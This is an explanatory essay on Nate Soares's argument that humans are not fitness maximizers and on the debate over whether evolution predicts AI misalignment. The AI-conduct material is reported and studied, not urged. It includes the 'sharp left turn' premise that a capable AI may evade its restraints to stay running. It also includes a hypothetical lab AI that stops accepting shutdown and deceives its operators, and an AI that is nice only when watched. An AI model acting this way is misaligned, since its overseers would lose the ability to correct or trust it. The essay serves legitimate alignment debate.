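# Nate Soares's "Humans aren't fitness maximizers" and the argument from evolution to AI misalignment

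## Inclusive genetic fitness and the argument from evolution

On 4 October 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI, published a short essay on the forum LessWrong, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. Soares argues that natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, but that humans care about many other things. People who worry about AI often cite this as a precedent. Strong selection for one result produced minds that want something else, and AI training, which also selects for results, might do the same.

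The essay is part of the series "2022 MIRI Alignment Discussion". ("Alignment" here means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.) Soares wrote it to answer people who disagreed when he said, as a step in an argument about AI, that humans do not maximize their fitness. The highest-rated comment on the essay makes the same objection. Some of this disagreement is about AI, but a surprising amount is about biology and what the word "fitness" covers.

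### Selection, kinship and Hamilton's rule

Natural selection is a change in the relative frequency of gene variants in a population, which happens when some variants help their carriers reproduce more than others do. Suppose that 1% of a population carries a variant A, and that carriers leave 1.1 surviving offspring for every one that the rest leave. Setting aside the complications of sexual reproduction, if *p* is the share of carriers now, the share in the next generation is

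*p′* = 1.1*p* / (1.1*p* + (1 − *p*)).

The first generation barely changes anything: 1% becomes about 1.1%. After a hundred generations more than 99% of the population carries A. Population size appears nowhere in the formula, so A would take over in a shrinking species just as it would in a growing one. (This matters later, when people ask whether eight billion humans count as a success by evolution's standard.)

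The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists among the field's founders, explain in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) how random mutations add up to adaptations. Most mutations do harm, but a few happen to improve reproduction, and those spread. Over many generations they accumulate into adaptations, which are working mechanisms, like the eye or the production of milk, that solved some problem affecting reproduction.

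An inherited trait can spread by helping its bearer have offspring or by helping the bearer's relatives have offspring, because relatives are more likely than strangers to carry the same trait. Inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) is an organism's contribution to the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by how closely they are related.

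The weight for a full sibling is one half, even though any two humans share nearly all their genes, because only variation within a breeding population counts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, explains this in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). A variant in your genome has a 50% chance of also being in your sister's, and he notes that the roughly 95% of genes humans share with chimpanzees is irrelevant.

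The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the consequence in 1964. Under what biologists now call Hamilton's rule, selection favours an act of help when

*rb* > *c*,

where *r* is the relatedness between helper and recipient, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Take an act that costs the helper one child and lets a full sibling raise three more. Then *rb* is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, and selection favours the act. Counting gene copies gives the same answer. A child carries a given variant of its parent's with probability ½ and a niece or nephew carries it with probability ¼, so the helper loses half an expected copy and gains three quarters of one. For a half-sibling, *r* is only ¼, *rb* falls to 0.75, and selection works against the very same act.

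In this dispute, a fitness maximizer is an agent that chooses every action for its effect on the agent's own IGF. Other things equal, it would value an extra niece exactly half as much as an extra child.

### Adaptation-executers

Tooby and Cosmides thought that no mechanism in the human mind works like that. Past selection built mechanisms that, together with input from the environment, produce behaviour now. They wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", a phrase later adopted in the AI debate. An adaptation-executer acts on evolved drives that promoted fitness in its ancestors' environment, whether or not they still do.

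Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman, Susan, who salts her eggs. They would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism matched the body's need for salt and the availability of salt in the Pleistocene, the epoch in which most human evolution took place. Someone who thinks people maximize fitness would instead ask how salting the eggs increases Susan's fitness. Susan may well have goals, but they are immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting a child.

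This position was contested when Tooby and Cosmides took it. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they complained that many researchers treated animals as fitness-strivers and looked for ways that present behaviour serves present reproduction. They quote Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the varied social strategies within a species might all express one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Tooby and Cosmides thought this view confused the selection process with the organism it produces. Selection is a feedback process that looks a little like goal-seeking from outside, and some parts of the mind do seek goals, so people easily attribute the "goal" of selection to the organism. They accepted this fiction as an aid to building models but objected to taking it literally.

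Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, two other evolutionary psychologists, had been blunter in 1988, in a passage that appears in *Response to Buller*, a reply to a critic of the field. They wrote that evolutionary psychology does not explain motivation, and that "no one imagines" that fitness is literally an overarching aim behind what people do. "No one" may have been a bit strong, given what Dunbar was writing that same year. But more than thirty years before Soares's essay, the people who developed evolutionary psychology were saying explicitly that humans do not aim at fitness.

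The 1990 paper also makes the claim that the AI argument relies on most. An adaptation reflects the conditions under which selection built it. Tooby and Cosmides argue that if the behaviour it produces is still adaptive, that is because present conditions resemble past ones in the relevant ways. Where conditions have changed in those ways, nothing keeps the behaviour in line with fitness.

The standard illustration is the taste for sugar, which Yudkowsky used in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) to introduce the distinction to readers interested in AI. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and valuable, and people who liked them ate better and left more descendants. Human taste buds have not changed since, but people can now eat ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors could have found. In Yudkowsky's example, a person wants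 chocolate, eats it, gains weight, gets fewer dates and has fewer children, which is the reverse of the pattern that made the taste common. He says that someone deliberately maximizing IGF would never eat a cookie unless starving.

That last line overstates the case, since eating one cookie reduces a person's fitness by almost nothing, and Yudkowsky doesn't quantify the steps he draws from chocolate to childlessness. The example works better as an illustration of the mechanism. Sweetness was a proxy that correlated with fitness while selection was at work, but can stop correlating with it afterwards. Contraception is a better example of a large and obvious loss of fitness.

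An animal that cared about fitness itself would never have invented the condom. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argues that selection produced a bundle of proxies instead because brains that learn from reward evolved many millions of years before brains that reason about distant consequences. An animal with the earlier kind of brain cannot work out that eating fatty food in autumn means surviving the winter and mating in spring, so the reward had to attach to something immediate, like the taste of fat. When human ancestors began to reason about consequences, they reasoned about how to get the rewards they already had. That took a small modification, while converting the whole system to a single explicit goal would have required a redesign, which selection cannot produce because it works by accumulating small changes. In addition, no brain contained the concept of natural selection until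 less than two centuries ago.

Yudkowsky borrows heavily from Tooby and Cosmides but disagrees with them about whether a pure fitness maximizer is possible. They suspected that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system, while he thinks it is possible in principle but that evolution had no practical way to do it. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, humans may fail to maximize fitness partly because of something peculiar to fitness as a target, and that failure would be weaker evidence about targets that a mind can represent and pursue.

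### From evolution to AI training

Developers of modern AI systems train a system's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. They choose a measure of good performance, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its score. A process that selects or trains a system, as this procedure does, is called an outer optimizer. If the resulting system pursues goals of its own, it is called an inner optimizer.

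Evolution and animals are likewise an outer and an inner optimizer. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that selection installed hunger, and the blogger worked out how to satisfy it by opening a refrigerator and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Inner misalignment occurs when the inner optimizer pursues a goal other than the one it was selected or trained on. Yudkowsky gives the human diet as an example in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes that after "training" on nothing but IGF, humans ended up preferring a food that did not exist during the training.

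Soares had set out the argument about AI in June 2022, four months before the essay on fitness, in *A central AI alignment problem*. The post is informal, and he remarks at the top that he isn't terribly happy with it. Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection optimized apes for IGF, and the humans who resulted do not optimize for IGF in their own thinking.
2. For a long time this hardly showed. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. That served fitness well enough, and they could not have reasoned about IGF in any case.
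3. When humans became able to reason abstractly, the ability carried over to almost everything, including rocket engineering, for which no ancestor had ever faced selection. Humans did not use it to replace their drives with calculations about IGF. They invented condoms.
4. At some point a developer will train an AI system whose abilities extend far beyond its training, to fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, and far enough to threaten the whole world.
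5. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so abilities have something to converge on. What the system aims at is a free parameter, and nothing of similar strength pulls it toward the developers' aims.
6. Staying in operation is useful for most aims, so a more capable system has reasons to get around the restraints that its training put in place.
7. Therefore, by default, the system's abilities will extend to the new domains and its good behaviour will not.

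Soares calls this predicted point the "sharp left turn". *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, notes that he was elaborating on an idea from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. In a follow-up post, Soares repeats that the turn would probably break good behaviour that developers had already achieved. This is a stronger claim than saying that good behaviour would fail to spread to new situations, and it rests on premise 6.

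Soares invents a company, OpenMind, to show what this would look like from inside a laboratory. OpenMind trains its AI in games and simulations, teaches it to let certain characters remove it from play, and finds that it answers moral questions as well as any others. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities increase sharply. The training that made it better at judging what is likely continues to work, but the training that made it accept shutdown does not, and the AI begins to deceive its operators when doing so is useful.

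The first three premises describe history, and the fourth is a forecast that Soares says he is summarizing, not arguing for. The argument depends mostly on the fifth and sixth. Evolution illustrates them, but one case cannot establish that they hold for minds in general. Soares calls humans "the one real example of intelligence being developed" that we have, but a commenter on the post asked whether raising a child is not another. The commenter also asked why an AI should become a coherent pursuer of goals at around the time it becomes a superhuman scientist, even if the two abilities have a common structure. Matter and energy are also fundamentally the same thing, yet people who learned to harness enormous amounts of energy did not thereby learn to make enormous amounts of matter.

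Soares also concedes that his prediction is hard to test. He expects AI systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, so he does not count good scores as much evidence against him. He observes that chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, and that this is little evidence of whether an enhanced chimp would give up its hunger drive once it understood IGF. He names two things that could change his mind in time to be useful: a technical understanding of intelligence that undercut his model, or AI systems passing certain thresholds of ability, which he does not specify, without any such turn.

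### A weak form and a strong form

People use the human case to support two conclusions, one much stronger than the other, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them.

The weak form of the argument is that a trained mind may not want what it was trained on. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with the AI researcher Jacob Cannell, the writer TekhneMakre summarizes it by saying that a process designed an optimizer "by selecting really hard for X", and the optimizer ended up trying to do Y. This is a counterexample to the claim that selecting hard enough for a result always produces a mind that wants that result. One clear exception refutes that claim, and it matters little whether evolution resembles AI training in its details, so the weak form needs only premise 1.

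The strong form is that by default a sufficiently capable AI *will* diverge from what its developers wanted, and that the outcome will be catastrophic. A single exception isn't enough to support this. We would also need reasons to think that divergence is the usual result, that AI training resembles evolution in the ways that caused it, and that a gap like the one between human desires and IGF would be disastrous in something much more powerful than a human. Thomas Kwa, commenting under Soares's October essay, puts the question in terms closer to engineering: if developers select for an AI that accepts correction while it is weaker than humans, will it still accept correction once it is stronger? The weak form gives us a reason to ask this, but accepting the strong form means being confident that the answer is no.

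So someone can accept that humans are poor fitness maximizers and still expect AI training to go well. An objection to premise 1 would weaken both forms of the argument, while an objection to the comparison between evolution and training would mostly weaken the strong form. In his October essay, Soares begins with premise 1, which he had hoped was uncontroversial, and argues separately for a version of the catastrophic claim.

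## What Soares argues, and the objections to his examples

Soares suspected that people who objected to his remarks about fitness were running several claims together, and he asked them to keep three apart:

1. Humans do not literally optimize for IGF. They regularly give some of it up for other things they value.
2. If an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include IGF, the future would not be particularly good.
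3. Minds in general have no strong tendency to become nice, and AIs will not by default leave humanity a significant share of the universe in a spirit of cooperation.

Soares expected his claim about goodness to draw more argument than his claim about humans, and he left niceness for a later post. He also pointed out that people can love their children without being fitness maximizers, since a fitness maximizer would love them for the sake of their genes.

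### The thought experiments

Soares argues that humans aren't fitness maximizers mostly by asking readers which offers they would accept. In one offer, you lose your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art and get a module that does what the enjoyment originally did, such as making you settle in safe places with plenty of food. The module does this by calculation, with more foresight than evolved feelings provide. Soares would refuse. Readers might object that potential mates like people who enjoy art, so he adds that the procedure also makes you more attractive, by exactly enough to cancel that loss. A fitness maximizer should now accept. Soares asks readers who still hesitate to check whether they are counting future offspring and relatives' offspring, or are just attached to the enjoyment.

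He then asks about children who are going to move from biological bodies to silicon and lose their genomes. Someone who cared about spreading genes would think that this destroyed almost everything of value, and Soares expects that most parents would go on loving their children. (The AI researcher Alex Turner questioned this example on the ground that fitness may not have to involve DNA.)

In the starkest offer, someone kills you now and replaces you with an entity that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. To a fitness maximizer, this would be about the best offer imaginable. Soares would turn it down, but he says he would eagerly accept the same deal if the replacement pursued his "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what he would want if he knew more and had thought for longer. This suggests that he objects to the replacement's goal and not only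 to dying, though the comparison is imperfect because he expects that a replacement with his own values would soon bring him back.

Shoshannah Tekofsky wrote the highest-rated comment under the essay and expanded that comment the same day into a rebuttal, now titled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* (2022). She thought the offer to remove the enjoyment of beauty mainly tests how people feel about invasive brain surgery, so she replaced the surgery with pills. One pill makes healthy food delicious and unhealthy food horrible, and she expected most people to take it or one of two others like it. In another variant, a genie offers to introduce you to your perfect mate, who will die in convulsions if ever exposed to fine art. Tekofsky claimed the vast majority of single people would still accept. She also argued that enjoying beauty regulates mood, which helps people cope with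 adversity, so giving it up would reduce fitness.

These variants don't separate fitness from the other things people want. One commenter would happily take the food pill to lose weight and live longer, and had not thought of having more children. Almost any theory of human motivation predicts that lonely people would give up art for a perfect partner. The point about mood is stronger, though Soares could presumably adjust his offer again, as he did for attractiveness. Tekofsky herself declined to be killed and replaced, and called herself "a bit of a mediocre IGF optimizer" in that respect.

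Some readers did give the other answers. Pasha Kamyshev, another commenter on Soares's essay, thought Soares was assuming that everyone's mind works like his own. Kamyshev does care that children have genomes, and would consider giving up visual enjoyment for ten extra children, but only if they were with Kamyshev's current wife, came painlessly and had enough resources for a good start in life. A pure fitness maximizer would want those conditions only so far as they led to more descendants.

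Martin Randall objected to the whole method. Telling people that you would trade away art, or your life, for more copies of your genes makes you look bad, which lowers your fitness. A fitness maximizer would also refuse, at least out loud, so a refusal is weak evidence that someone isn't one. Alex Flint answered that we can still ask ourselves the question privately. Randall replied that people are imperfect liars, so a mind built to maximize fitness might well hide that aim from itself.

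Randall is right that the answers are weak evidence. But if people sincerely don't find fitness among their aims, then whatever is maximizing it must work outside conscious deliberation, and it should still show up in what they do.

### What people do with the chance to have more children

Soares concedes that no psychologically small change would greatly raise a person's fitness, because evolution would probably have found it already. Turner doubted this because he thinks evolution cannot act directly on high-level traits, such as how readily someone cheats when they know of a mating opportunity. A simpler objection to the concession is that evolution could only have found changes that raised fitness in past environments. A strong urge to donate sperm would be a fairly small change to a man's psychology, and today it could give him many more children.

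Yet sperm banks pay donors, which the commenter TekhneMakre considered blatant evidence against fitness maximization, since maximizers would pay the banks. TekhneMakre also asked how many men have had their sperm tested. Randall, who had looked into it, replied that banks accept only 1–10% of applicants, that customers pass over many of the accepted donors, and that the rules on abstinence and regular donation make it harder to find a partner. Randall still counted it as evidence, but thought it was less decisive than it first looks.

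*Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*, a study based on interviews, supports the acceptance figure, citing a finding that banks accept only 4% of applicants. But the other 96% includes men who drop out as well as men the banks reject, and a fitness maximizer would not drop out. Even with a 4% chance of acceptance, if an accepted donor had 20 children (a number chosen for illustration), an application would produce 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 expected children, which is a lot for some paperwork and a few clinic visits. Yet most men never apply, and researchers report that those who do are motivated by money, curiosity about their sperm quality, and altruism.

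Ben Pace made a similar argument about women. A woman has hundreds of thousands of eggs, and with modern medicine other women can carry her children. Pace guessed that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and that in a world of maximizers rich women would pay poor women to bear thousands. Tekofsky answered that any woman who tried would face a severe backlash, and her children might too. Donating eggs through a clinic is more respectable, but screening is strict there too. *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors* reports that only 2.5% of applicants to an American egg bank in 2018 and 2019 ended up with frozen eggs available for use. So the opportunity is smaller than Pace suggests, though this doesn't explain why so few people look for a way around the obstacles.

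Tekofsky offered the example of fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm on patients, and they are probably the best candidates for real maximizers. In the discussion of her post, the writer Gwern observed that even they fell far short. None of the doctors he had read about had bribed colleagues to use them as donors, or spent their considerable savings on a dozen surrogate pregnancies. Ordinary human incompetence doesn't explain this, since they only had to write a cheque.

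Birth rates in the general population support the same conclusion. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. UN figures in *Did you know?*, on the demography site N-IUSSP, show that by 2024, 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68% of the world's people, had fertility below 2.1, roughly the replacement rate that keeps a population constant. The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick concluded in 2026 that humanity is probably now below replacement, as the news site IntelliNews reported in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, but the UN's central projection is that global fertility will not fall below that rate for another two decades.

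Some of this reflects cost and circumstance rather than what people want, but people also say they want small families. UNFPA, the UN's population agency, surveyed over 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries. Its report, *Lives, Choices and Futures*, found that two children was the most common ideal in five of seven regions. In the two sub-Saharan African regions it was three or four, according to a United Nations briefing on the survey. Selection depends on relative numbers, so low average fertility is not a failure by its standard. But when most people have few children, anyone who wanted to outreproduce their neighbours would find it unusually easy, and few people try.

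Tekofsky's main reply was that people trade quantity of children for quality. They wait for a better partner, or have fewer children and give each one more, which could leave them with more descendants in the end. The review *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* describes how modern economies made children expensive, because children no longer help with production and need long schooling to compete for skilled work. Many evolutionary demographers have argued that small families may therefore be adaptive.

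Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this on 13,672 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and on all their descendants up to 2009. For each member of the cohort they estimated

*F* = Σ *r*ᵢ*v*ᵢ,

where the sum runs over living descendants, *rᵢ* is the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, and *vᵢ* is the number of further children that the descendant can expect to have. A grandchild who can expect 1.2 more children adds ¼ × 1.2 = 0.3.

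Children from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more, and some of the social and economic benefit of small families lasted as far as the great-grandchildren. But small families did not lead to more descendants. Estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children a person had, without levelling off even in the largest families. People had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximized fitness.

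This is strong evidence against the idea that small families bring greater genetic success in later generations, at least in this cohort. The data are observational and come from one part of one country with a generous welfare state, and *F* leaves out help given to nieces and nephews. But Goodman and colleagues note that shorter studies in other rich countries found similar results. Their own results fit an explanation from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan that would make parents adaptation-executers. He argues that people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these once led to more surviving children, and that people now limit their families to get them.

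Tekofsky's argument fits the past better, and she argued that humans were much better at maximizing fitness before conditions began to change so fast. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found evidence that quantity of offspring did trade off against quality. However, we would also expect humans to have maximized fitness better in the past if they were following proxies that used to work.

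Tekofsky said that if modern parents are mistaken about how much favoring quality over quantity in children increases their fitness, they are bad optimizers, but still optimizers. Rob Bensinger proposed testing this by imagining that having many poor children with few prospects produced more descendants. He argued that a parent who was maximizing fitness would be strongly tempted to do it, while one who reacted with revulsion would care about the children's happiness for its own sake.

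Tekofsky also said that during her first pregnancy she came to feel part of an organism spanning generations, whose needs came before her own. She took this as a sign of a drive toward fitness. A commenter on her post gave what I think is the natural evolutionary reading, that a fitness maximizer would have cared about her cousins in the same way all along, in proportion to relatedness, so a feeling that begins with pregnancy looks like an evolved drive to care for one's own child.

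By then Tekofsky had withdrawn the rebuttal. She explained that she had been using "optimizer" in the everyday sense, in which a student who studies nearly all the time is optimizing for grades even if they spend one evening a week with a partner. A commenter replied that an optimizer, in a stricter sense, keeps searching openly and creatively for new ways to get much more of what it wants. Hardly anyone pursues fitness that way. Tekofsky had also predicted that people who want children regardless of their sex drive will make up most of the population within a few generations. Several commenters accepted some version of this, but the prediction is about how selection may change humans later, and Soares's claim is about humans now.

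### Why a near miss may not be good enough

One objection is that even if nobody maximizes fitness, people do care about children, which seems fairly close, so perhaps it would be fine for an AI to care about friendship, art and fun alongside some alien goals. Soares answers that the best option by any given measure is often an extreme one, and that measures which agree about ordinary options tend to disagree about extreme ones. An AI that leaves its training conditions and starts to optimize in earnest will have options it never had before. It will choose among them by its own measure, so any mismatch with human values is likely to grow.

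A toy example shows how this works. An agent always picks the sweetest food on offer, and what we care about is calories.

| Food | Sweetness | Calories |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 5 | 5 |
| Roots | 2 | 4 |
| Sucralose (an artificial sweetener) | 100 | 0 |

While only fruit and roots are available, the agent picks fruit, which is both the sweetest option and the one with the most calories, so an observer couldn't tell whether it was after sweetness or calories. Once sucralose is also available, the same agent picks that, and its calorie intake falls from 5 to 0 even though it could still choose fruit.

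Giving the agent some concern for calories may not help. Suppose it maximizes sweetness plus *w* times calories. Fruit scores 5 + 5*w* and sucralose scores 100, so the agent picks fruit only if *w* is greater than 19. An agent that cares equally about both (*w* = 1) still gets no calories. But this result assumes the agent always wants more sweetness. If sweetness above 5 adds nothing, sucralose scores only 5, and any positive *w* makes the agent choose fruit.

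Turner's objection depends on much the same point. He thought the argument from extremes proved too much, and asked readers to imagine a copy of him that also values coffee at $40 a month and endorses valuing it that much. If any mismatch in values grows under optimization, Turner and his copy should end up badly at odds once one of them starts "really optimizing". That seems wrong, because with $4,000 a month to spend, the copy would still put 99% of it toward things they both value, and the share would rise with more money.

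The coffee example does refute the claim that every mismatch grows. It is also a very favourable case, because the copy has all of Turner's values exactly, plus one cheap extra that is easy to satisfy. The agent in the food example never had the right value to begin with, only something that went along with it. Soares thinks that human love for children relates to fitness in this second way, since it would survive the loss of their genomes. Whether an AI's values would be more like the coffee or the sucralose depends on how training forms them, and the argument from extremes cannot settle that. (Quintin Pope, another commenter, thought that evolution tells us very little about it.)

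Soares also considers the objection that evolution isn't an agent and cannot want anything. On this view, there is no fact about whether it "wanted" many descendants or many copies of a genome, and humans cannot have failed it. He agrees, and thinks this makes matters worse. Humans would not change their behavior even if evolution could complain, and an AI might treat us similarly. It might decide that human wishes are too incoherent to count as clear goals, and not care much about them anyway. The comparison is a little unfair to humans, who can state objections and correct a system during training. But objecting only helps if the AI cares about objections or people can still change it.

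### Whether niceness comes by default

If an AI did care about other people's objections, it might not need to share the rest of human values. Soares describes the hope that an AI could come to care because it has to deal with other intelligent creatures, who treat it better when they can understand and trust it. Similar pressures made humans nice, fair and honest, so they might do the same for AI, especially if developers were trying to make that happen. Such an AI could have strange tastes and still leave us room to pursue ours.

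He called this wishful thinking in the essay and gave his reasons within two weeks, in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). Kindness spread among human ancestors because it helped them reproduce, presumably by making alliances easier. But a mind can get allies by other means, such as building a record of honesty or making its thoughts easy to inspect. Even minds that adopt some of their partners' goals can differ in many ways, including how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice.

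Soares also finds it plausible that human empathy depends on a quirk of the brain. People may model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagining someone's pain is itself a little painful. An AI built differently might respond to the same training without developing anything similar. Even an AI that became somewhat nice might not stay that way. If it were nice only when a smiling human was in front of the camera, it might notice the inconsistency and resolve it by dropping niceness altogether, rather than extending it to everyone as we would hope. Soares grants that each of these specific stories is implausible, but argues that small differences in how a mind resolves its conflicts can lead to large differences in what it ends up valuing.

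Shard theory is the view that a mind's values are many context-dependent drives formed by reward during learning. A commenter who had reviewed most of the early posts on the theory agreed with Soares that niceness won't simply happen, but thought developers don't need to repeat the evolutionary process that produced it. If empathy depends on a particular design, they can study that design and build something like it. The commenter also expected an AI that valued altruism, and endorsed valuing it, to avoid resolving its internal conflicts in ways it could foresee would destroy that value. But the commenter agreed with Soares that it is probably not easy to get through the earlier period, when the AI has picked up some altruism but does not yet endorse it.

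## What evolution selected for, and whether humanity scores well on it

Jacob Cannell sees human evolution as a great success, not the case of misalignment that Soares describes. Cannell published *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* in 2023, a year after Soares's essay on fitness, but in it he criticizes the passage about condoms in Soares's earlier post on the sharp left turn.

### Cannell's case for success

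In the AI scenario that people fear, Cannell says, humanity builds AI for its own purposes, the AI pursues different goals, and humanity dies out, which scores zero by humanity's own standard. The matching failure for evolution would be a species that became intelligent and then died out, perhaps because intelligence led its members to stop reproducing. Cannell therefore scores humans by the number of copies of their genes, and says they beat a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000.

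He gives no population figures, but the claim holds up. The UN put the human population at 8.2 billion in 2025, according to the news agency Sputnik (2026). A ten-thousandth of that is 820,000, and no other great ape species comes close. Chimpanzees and western gorillas, the most numerous, number no more than a few hundred thousand each. (The baseline is a little flattering, since humans have hunted the other apes and cleared their forests.)

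Cannell also thought humans would become the most successful species ever if current trends continued. That looks less likely now. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project that the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, as the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026) reported, while the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. But the population could fall far below either peak without much changing the comparison with apes.

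Cannell argues that if intelligence tended to turn species against reproduction, we might find traces of species this had happened to, such as the ruins of cities built by ancient relatives of elephants, but we find none. This is weak evidence, as Cannell came close to admitting in the comments. He listed three explanations for the missing ruins: such failures are rare; they are common among intelligent species, but hardly any species becomes intelligent; or intelligent species usually become post-biological, so there is only ever one case to observe. He favoured a mixture of the second and third, neither of which implies that the failure is rare.

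Cannell doesn't think the many people who have few or no children count against his view. He argues that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and that a species whose members all reproduced at the same rate would not evolve. He accuses Soares of a "naive engineer fallacy", which means criticizing one part of a design while ignoring how well the whole performs.

Cannell also denies that a mind that calculated its fitness would have been a better design. In his dialogue with TekhneMakre, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he argues that an agent working out how everything affects its IGF would fail miserably on the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses, and that the best design is a very complicated bundle of proxies, much as shard theory describes. His example is Elon Musk, who has many children without seeming to aim consciously at fitness. The power limit is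 a good explanation of why nobody calculates IGF in everyday life, but it doesn't explain as well why people who know about sperm banks mostly ignore them, because seeing that opportunity takes very little computation.

Cannell also put the argument formally. Let *B* be what human brains aim at, *E* be evolutionary fitness, and *W*₀ be the state of the world before brains began to reshape it. Then

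*W*ₜ = opt(*W*₀, *B*), and *E*(*W*ₜ) is large.

Brains have steered the world toward *B* for about 10,000 years, and the resulting world scores very high on *E*. Cannell concludes that any gap between *B* and *E* had little effect.

That conclusion depends on what counts as "little". *E* might have risen far more if brains had aimed at it directly. When a commenter pressed Cannell on this, he replied that by success he meant only avoiding extinction or near-extinction. By that standard, a future that achieved 1% of the possible value would not be a failure, just as we wouldn't say someone with $100 billion had failed to get rich because $100 trillion was available. He pointed out that people at MIRI predict that AI will kill everyone, not merely that it will cost us 99% of the future's possible value.

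This is a fair reply to the strong form of the argument from evolution, which predicts catastrophe. But it doesn't answer the weak form, or Soares's claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only as much as humans care about IGF. A future with 1% of its possible value would count as "not particularly good".

### Copies or shares

TekhneMakre objected that Cannell used the wrong measure, because selection favours a larger share of the gene pool, not a larger number of copies. To separate the two, TekhneMakre imagined a gene variant that helps its carriers but harms the species as a whole.

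Here is an illustration with made-up numbers, again ignoring the complications of sexual reproduction. Carriers of A have 5% more offspring than non-carriers. Each copy of A also slightly reduces everyone's reproduction, so that once A is universal, everyone has 10% fewer offspring than they otherwise would. The harm falls on carriers and non-carriers alike, so it does nothing to slow A down. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5% a generation. For A to go from 1% of the population to 99%, that ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes

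ln 9801 / ln 1.05 ≈ 188 generations.

After that, each generation is 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 times the size of the last, so the population halves about every 12 generations.

The species will also have been shrinking for a long time. If it was only just replacing itself at the start, and the harm grows in proportion to A's share, it loses more than 99% of its members while A is spreading. By generation 188, selection has spread A to nearly every remaining member, but A is failing by Cannell's measure because there are about 40% fewer copies of it than when it was rare.

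TekhneMakre's variant B does the reverse, slightly harming its carriers but helping everyone. It disappears, although it would have increased the total number of gene copies. TekhneMakre acknowledged that selection comes closer to favouring total copies while a species has room to grow, but the species soon fills its niche, and then one variant can gain copies only if others lose them.

Cannell replied that selection also acts on larger units. A population in which A spread might lose to other populations, and organisms have evolved many defences against genes that spread by harming the body they are in. He compared a species to a corporation, which still pursues profit even if most of its innovation comes from competition between employees. But a species has much weaker checks on internal competition than a corporation, whose managers can stop it when it hurts profits. TekhneMakre answered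 that nearly all the selection that shaped humans took place within the species. This seems right as biology, and it means that the size of the human population is weak evidence of what selection was favouring.

Humanity as a whole cannot do well or badly on the relative measure, though, because shares of the human gene pool always add up to 100%. Growing to eight billion people therefore doesn't count as success. Only gene variants and the individuals who carry them can gain or lose, so the question is again what individuals do when they have a chance to spread their genes.

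### Selection-misalignment

TekhneMakre had argued that humans are misaligned with evolution, but by the end of the dialogue thought this made little sense, because evolution has no utility function. TekhneMakre was using "utility function" to mean a ranking of long-run futures held by an agent that plans how to reach the better ones, and evolution doesn't plan. On this view, evolution is more like a program that searches for fast chip layouts, which optimizes something but has no goals for the rest of the world. Cannell disagreed. He thinks any process that keeps pushing the world in one direction is an optimizer, and that its direction is its utility function.

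To restate the argument, TekhneMakre introduced two terms:

- **Selection-misalignment** occurs when a process selects strongly for X and produces a strategic agent that pursues some other goal, Y.
- **Values-misalignment** occurs when one agent makes another, and the second pursues a goal that tramples on the goals of the first.

Humans are selection-misaligned with evolution, but they can't be values-misaligned with it because it has no values. Developers decide from day to day which changes to an AI system to keep, and TekhneMakre claims that the criteria they use need not become the system's goals. If the system then overrides what the developers want, it is also values-misaligned with them. Restating the argument this way weakens it very little, since Soares had already agreed that evolution cannot want anything.

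The two never agreed about the future. TekhneMakre argued that the growth in human numbers was a by-product. People develop technology for their own reasons, technology gives them power, and for now that power results in more copies of human DNA. TekhneMakre thought we could learn what people really want by looking at what they do once they no longer need these things as a means to something else. TekhneMakre hoped the era in which DNA multiplies would end, and was repelled by the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre.

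Cannell called it circular to say that human success is temporary, because this assumes that humans will abandon their genes, which is a prediction of the theory under dispute. He argued that we should update only on what has already happened.

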